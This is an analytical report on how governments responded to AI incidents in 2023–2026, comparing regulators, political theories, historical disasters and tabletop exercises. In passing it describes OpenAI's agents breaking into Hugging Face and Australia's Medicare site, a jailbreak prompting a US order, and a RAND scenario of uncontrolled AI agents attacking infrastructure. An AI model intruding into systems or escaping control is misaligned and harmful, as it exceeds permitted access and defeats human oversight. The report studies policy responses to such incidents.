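In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had become attached to one before he killed himself that February. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Earlier that month, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children.

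State attorneys general mostly responded with letters. On 25 August 2025, 44 of them warned leading AI companies that they would be held accountable if they knowingly harmed children. The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about the deaths on 5 September, and they had more leverage because OpenAI needed their approval to restructure. Texas had already gone further on 18 August, when it sent Meta and Character.AI legally binding investigative demands.

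On 11 September the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without alleging that anyone has broken the law. The companies had to answer but did not have to change anything.

The FTC's orders came 16 days after the Raine lawsuit but nearly 11 months after the Setzer lawsuit. The 11-month gap is the fairer measure, since the Setzer lawsuit already described a named victim and a specific product. Officials seem to have acted because cases accumulated, and it is hard to say which one was decisive.

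New York and California have imposed safety duties specifically on operators of companion chatbots. Both states' laws require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires operators to remind users that they are not talking to a human. California's, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind minors that they are talking to a machine. Character.AI had barred under-18s from open-ended chats before California's law took effect.

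Italy had been much quicker to protect children from the same kind of product. In February 2023 the Garante ordered the maker of Replika, another companion chatbot, to stop processing Italians' data, partly because the app had no real age check. The Garante based the order on risks to children and vulnerable adults, not on a particular injury.

### Do victims and an existing law predict a quick order?

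The table ranks the measures from highest to lowest on the severity scale and includes the June 2026 order for comparison. For Grok, it counts time from the last week of December.

| Event | Measure | Lag from public harm or warning | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak in Fable 5 | Commerce's order to Anthropic | About 1 day | 5 in form, 6 in effect |
| ChatGPT data leak | Italy's ban on processing | 10 days | 6 |
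| Grok images | Indonesia's block | 10–16 days | 6 |
| Grok images | India's order to review and report | 2–8 days | 4 |
| Chatbots and minors | Demands from Texas, then the FTC | About 10 and 11 months after the first lawsuit | 4 |
| Tumbler Ridge | Canada's summons and request for safeguards; no binding safety order | More than 284 days without an order | 3 |

Victims and an existing statute predict quick orders better than the size of the possible harm does. Warnings that AI might kill everyone have not led any government to order a developer to do anything. Among harms that had already happened, severity and the strength of the response were almost inversely related, since eight deaths in Canada led to talks and a limited data leak in Italy led to a suspension.

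But the American and Canadian cases count heavily against the claim. Both had named victims, and both countries had laws on negligence and crime. The FTC also had a general statute against unfair and deceptive practices. The British case counts against the claim too, because an unusually relevant statute led first to an investigation rather than an order. So does the response to ChatGPT in the rest of the EU in 2023. People used it across the continent, and every EU regulator could have applied the same article of the GDPR as Italy, but none of the others banned it.

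An authority's power to stop a service before proving a breach predicts a fast order better than the type of harm does. Italy's Garante used this power against ChatGPT and Replika, and again against DeepSeek in 2025. Indonesia and Malaysia could order internet providers to block a site, and the US Commerce Department could restrict foreign access with one letter. Ofcom and the FTC had to build a case first, and no Canadian regulator had clear authority over when a chatbot company calls the police. The authority also has to be willing to use the power, since Italy's neighbours had it and did not act. This explanation was fitted to the cases after the fact, so it needs testing on new ones.

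Visible victims may matter more for new laws than for the speed of orders. The Grok images led to prohibitions in Britain and the EU within months, and the deaths of teenagers helped persuade California to regulate companion chatbots. A victim can be too unlike an ordinary user to have this effect. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim of OpenAI's agents, but as a technology company it could defend itself, and seven weeks passed between OpenAI's admission and a Senate inquiry.

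The differences in speed may come from the agencies and their procedures rather than from a preference for one kind of harm. Privacy and online safety regulators can act only when a case involves personal data or a service that reaches the public, so an unreleased model with hacking ability may fall outside their powers. National security officials can act on such a model but have little reason to take up a leaked chat history. The evidence here doesn't show how the same official would weigh an injured user against a dangerous model that nobody outside the laboratory can use.

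The European Commission comes closest to handling both harms to users and frontier risks. It ordered X to preserve documents about Grok within about two weeks of the first reports, but asked formal questions about escaped AI agents only later in the year, after companies had disclosed the incidents in July. The comparison is uneven because the Commission had enforced its law on online platforms for more than two years when the Grok scandal began, but gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, after the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

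## Why do similar events get different responses?

A government's response to an alarming event usually depends on more than the event itself. After past disasters with drugs, reactors and aircraft, it also depended on whether anyone had already drafted a rule, whether leaders wanted one, and how close the regulator was to the company. The AI cases of 2026 look similar, but there are too few to show how much each condition matters.

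### Three theories of why governments act

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Because the public learns of the event so soon, officials have little chance to deal with the problem quietly. Birkland also found that an event leads to more debate about prevention when an organised group is ready to make use of it. Scientists and engineers played this role after earthquakes, but there was no such group for hurricanes.

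For AI, the theory predicts that a visible attack will get more attention than a rising benchmark score or an intrusion that nobody hears about for months. The July break-in at Hugging Face fits this prediction well, since members of Congress were promoting bills within days of OpenAI's admission. The June suspension of Anthropic's models does not fit, because Amazon's finding had no known victim and officials heard about it in private. But Birkland was explaining how issues reach the public agenda, and the Commerce Department could send a letter without any public attention.

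John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) argues that policy changes when three largely independent things come together: problems that worry people, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes the public mood and who holds office. This often happens because a persistent advocate attaches an existing proposal to a new problem. On this account, an AI incident leads to a law only if a suitable bill exists and political conditions allow it to pass. The law may also fit an older problem better than it fits the incident.

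In 2026 Congress had a problem to address and several proposals, but not enough political support to pass them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a *New York Times* report that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bill on safety testing in April, on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The bill was still stalled in late September, and Representative Ted Lieu had not found enough support for his kill-switch bill.

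Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) why a policy can barely change for years and then change abruptly, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. A small circle of officials and interest groups controls a subject as long as most people view it favourably, and warnings accumulate with little effect. When that view changes, other institutions take up the subject, and policy can change far more than the latest event would justify.

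American AI policy has shown some of these features. Two technology investors, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, led it at the start of Trump's second term and left those posts in 2026. By November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, was in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center sees this as part of an effort to treat model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy. The theory is hard to prove wrong because it predicts abrupt changes but not which warning will set one off.

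### Thalidomide, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX

| Event | First official restriction | Lasting US rule | Time from event to rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| German maker withdraws thalidomide, late November 1961 | None in the US, where the drug never had approval | Drug law of October 1962: makers must prove that a drug works and wait for approval | About 10 months |
| Reactor accident at Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 | Shutdown of similar reactors within about two months | Emergency planning rule, August 1980 | About 17 months |
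| Second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, 10 March 2019 | Groundings after one to three days | Aircraft certification law, December 2020 | About 21 months |

**Thalidomide** was a sedative that caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for more safety data and never approved the drug. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was struggling when the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story on 15 July 1962. President Kennedy signed a version of it 87 days later.

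This closely fits Kingdon's theory. The law's best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. The number of victims doesn't explain the response either, since West Germany had thousands and did not pass a comparable law until 1976.

The 1962 law also ended a rule that let a new drug go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time. The proposed American AI Security Act would give AI developers a similar default if the government missed its deadline.

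Two events at American nuclear plants had nearly the same technical cause, but only the one with visible damage led to new rules. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a relief valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and the staff closed off the valve before any serious damage occurred. An engineer at the company that made both reactors warned colleagues that the sequence could be dangerous at full power, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not make other plants change their procedures. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and operators, misled by their instruments, also cut back the cooling. Part of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area.

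Two crashes of the **Boeing 737 MAX** killed 346 people. After the first, in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to handle the suspected fault and let the aircraft keep flying. After the second, China grounded the aircraft within a day, and the EU and UK did so within two. The FAA said on the second day that it had no basis to ground the aircraft, then grounded it on the third, citing new evidence that included satellite tracking data.

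The regulators had similar evidence, but their decisions had different consequences. The FAA had certified the aircraft, and Boeing is one of America's largest exporters, so grounding the aircraft meant casting doubt on the FAA's own work and harming an American company. China had neither problem and was in a trade dispute with the United States. The FAA was the first of these regulators to let the aircraft fly again, in November 2020, and China's regulator was the last. Loyalty to a national manufacturer would explain that order, although the FAA also had the closest access to Boeing's repairs.

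All three lasting rules took 10 to 21 months. At the start of December 2026, less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face break-in, so the lack of a federal AI law by then is weak evidence that none will follow.

### What people do when they play governments

In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials or companies and work through an invented crisis. The research organisation RAND has run 52 two-hour sessions on nine AI scenarios, according to Girven in the team's newsletter.

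*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four of these sessions. Players advised the US president after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

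The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If an AI agent had acted alone, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks, which was incompatible with the first response. Uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive action. This fits how officials reacted differently to a jailbreak that still seemed usable in June and a break-in that had apparently ended by the time OpenAI admitted responsibility.

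Time pressure had a similar effect in another RAND scenario, about a race to build human-level AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who expected the winner to gain a lasting advantage wanted a response that would bypass normal government procedures.

European officials had more trouble deciding whether to act at all. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each with senior policymakers from Germany, the Netherlands and France. Between 15 and 20 officials played cabinet members whose government had funded the developer of FlowGPT, a model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also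 had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

In Intelligence Rising, a longer-running game, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024. Government teams were usually slow and reacted to problems that the previous generation of AI had caused. Teams sometimes took strong early action on safety and then lost interest. Most attempts to nationalise a company came near the end of a game, and American teams very rarely used the Defense Production Act.

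Some of these results come partly from the rules. The designers set the game up so that companies would race ahead unless governments planned for it. An American team that tried to nationalise a company had to pass extra checks representing Congress or the courts, which helps explain why nationalisation was harder for the United States. Each turn covered about two years, so the game cannot show whether a government would act within a day or a month. The three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the review, for which they had completed record forms from only 17 of the 43 games.

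RAND's sessions have other limits. Of the 50 players in the Robot Insurgency sessions, 17 were current or former government officials, and one session had only one official among its 12 players. The players were giving advice in an emergency that had already begun, so their choices are better evidence of how officials might respond than of what would first make them step in. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs of a pandemic scenario, but even those had only 119 participants in total. Players in an exercise also don't risk losing an election or being sued by a company.

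In 2026 OpenAI and Meta both delayed models for safety reasons. By contrast, no company team in the Intelligence Rising games ever delayed its most advanced system because of an imminent safety concern, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. The systems in the games were far more powerful, so the stakes differ, but real companies may be more cautious than the players expected.

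### The American testing centre

CAISSI, the US Commerce Department testing centre formerly known as CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. It hired a director in April 2026 who lost the job within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the centre's parent institute has since run both.

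CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

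The United States made its strongest intervention despite its poor testing capacity. In June, officials acted on Amazon's report and a quick review by the National Security Agency (NSA), while CAISI mainly judged Anthropic's fixes. Britain has the larger testing budget but has not suspended any model. Whether a government acts seems to depend more on its legal power than on its expertise, though expertise affects whether it acts on good evidence.

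A weak centre can also leave officials unaware that anything has happened. The government has no standard way to test how safely agents behave. Sayash Kapoor, who studies such tests, gives the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake along the way, which a test that checks only the booking would miss. Similarly, a test that checked only whether an agent had found information on medicine spending would have missed the intrusion into Australia's Medicare site.

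### Leaders, China and national champions

President Trump has argued that regulation would help China compete with the US, and in September he told the United Nations that the US would reject any "globalist" attempt to control AI. Yet in June his administration had forced an American company to withdraw two models. A leader's stated position therefore seems more useful for predicting decisions on general laws and treaties, which a president has to support publicly, than for predicting an order against one company.

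Fear of China makes American officials less willing to slow the country's developers as a group, but more willing to control who uses a model. Trump gave this fear as a reason for cancelling the first signing of his AI order in May, and suspicion of Chinese access may have contributed to the June order. An event that suggests a foreign rival has gained access is therefore more likely to bring a quick American response than one that suggests development is moving too fast.

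European leaders have a similar worry about both the United States and China. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen met senior officials on 4 September to prepare her annual speech, and AI dominated the discussion. According to Parekh, commissioners have since asked whether tougher rules would harm Europe's economy if nobody else followed. They had reached no conclusion by late September.

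European governments may find it easier to act because they would mostly be restricting foreign companies. The FlowGPT exercise and the FAA's hesitation over Boeing both suggest that governments are slower to act against a company they have supported. A European government would face this problem with France's Mistral, for example, but hardly with OpenAI.

The United States treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently in June, and bad relations with the government are a plausible reason. Good relations also have limits, as shown by the case of Nvidia, a chipmaker rather than a frontier developer. Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board in November to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive after a scandal, according to Lau and colleagues. Around the same time, the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a former major Nvidia customer, and tightened the rules on renting out Nvidia's chips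 abroad.

### The November 2026 elections

The Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. It is hard to tell how much AI contributed. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. But NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) describes a campaign about the cost of living and corruption. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favours strict AI rules, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important issue.

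Incoming committee leaders have promised many investigations. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said his party would investigate Nvidia's leadership and the administration's handling of chip exports. House Democrats have already begun to examine whether Nvidia holdings linked to Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions as commerce secretary. That inquiry could matter to frontier developers too, because the Commerce Department issued the June order to Anthropic.

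In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale also expects questions about CAISI's independence, the Pentagon's relations with AI developers, and how companies test and monitor their models, and says companies' donations to the White House ballroom project may attract attention. The law firm advises companies on such inquiries, so it has a commercial interest in predicting many of them.

The Democrats have not agreed on who should lead this work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because they want to keep their authority over AI. In the Senate, Schumer beat a challenger who had supported a joint committee. Baumgartner and Jones would expect the choice of committee to matter, because a new committee would be less attached to earlier policy.

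Passing laws will be harder than holding hearings. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On the seat counts so far, that would take 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives, along with all the Democrats.

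Wiblin suggests several ways around a veto. Congress could put AI measures, such as more money for CAISSI, into spending or defence bills that a president finds hard to reject. The Senate could refuse to confirm officials with unwelcome views on AI. Committees could make company staff answer questions under oath, for example about unpublished safety tests. He believes that the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation did the most to build support for action in Congress, and that overcoming a veto would take another shock at least as large. He offers no direct evidence for either claim, though the second is close to what Birkland's theory predicts.

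From January 2027, inquiries and binding demands for information are likely to become more common in Washington, regardless of what AI companies do. Anyone who later counts interventions will have to allow for this, because an incident in February 2027 could lead to a subpoena when an identical one in October 2026 led only to a letter. Suspensions will still depend mostly on the executive branch. States may act sooner than Congress, since Democrats won new attorney general offices in five states and Trump cannot veto a state investigation.

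### The United States, the EU, the UK and China

| | Can officials stop a model quickly? | Technical capacity | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, through export controls, if foreigners have access | $10 million a year for CAISSI, plus the NSA's experts | Fear of slowing American developers |
| European Union | Rarely under the AI Act; often under data protection law | About 40 people in the Commission's AI safety unit | Legal procedure and fear of acting alone |
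| United Kingdom | No, if the concern is a dangerous capability | About eight times CAISSI's budget | No law on frontier AI |
| China | Yes, before or after public release | Not public | Probably the wish for strong national developers |

Government responses can vary most in the United States, where a few officials can use a broad power within hours, as they did in June, but no law obliges them to act. They may therefore impose a suspension on a company after one event and not respond to a worse one the next month.

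The EU responds more slowly and predictably because the AI Act sets out each step in advance. But legislators designed the Act before most people had used a chatbot, and its exemption for research and testing may cover the 2026 break-ins. The Act's scientific panel of 60 experts has existed only since June.

Britain can learn a lot about a model but has to persuade the company or hope that another government acts. A British member of Parliament complained to the *New York Times* that governments think in years, not in weeks or months.

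China is the hardest country to compare with others. Its regulators review chatbots before release, so they can hold back a model without a public event or order. A lack of visible interventions against Chinese developers could mean that officials rarely object, or that they object early and in private. The Intelligence Rising games do not help much, because most of them took place in Britain and the United States. Their Chinese teams readily nationalised companies and took safety seriously, but this mainly shows how people in those two countries imagine the Chinese government.

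### Limits on what the cases can prove

There are too few cases to separate the possible causes of these different responses statistically. At least five conditions vary between the cases: technical capacity, leaders' positions, fear of China, relations with the company and elections. Even if each were simply present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations. Governments have suspended a general-purpose model or chatbot in only seven of the cases described so far: Italy acted against Replika, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, South Korea against DeepSeek, Indonesia and Malaysia against Grok, and the United States against Anthropic's two models. Three of the seven involve the same Italian authority, and only the American case concerned a dangerous capability.

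Officials also make many of the decisions in secret. The US government has not published its reasons for the June order or the framework for reviewing new models. Internal documents can change the explanation for a decision when they become public, as Emil Michael's memorandum did in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Similar documents may exist for other decisions.

Possible triggers often occur together. In September 2026, Coxon's resignation, Amodei's call for a slowdown and OpenAI's disclosures about government sites came within weeks of one another, shortly before the White House accord. Researchers would normally compare that month with a similar month in which one of these events didn't happen, but no such month exists.

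The largest gap in the evidence is events that led to no response, because the public may never hear of them. Suppose companies privately report 20 serious flaws to officials in a year and officials act on two. If the press learns of both actions and one of the 18 ignored reports, officials will appear to have acted on two of three reports, when they acted on two of 20.

The Davis-Besse incident became widely known only because investigators looked into the history of the Three Mile Island accident. They had access to the manufacturer's memos and the regulator's files. No public inquiry has yet had comparable access to the records of AI developers and the officials who deal with them, although from January congressional committees could demand some of those records.
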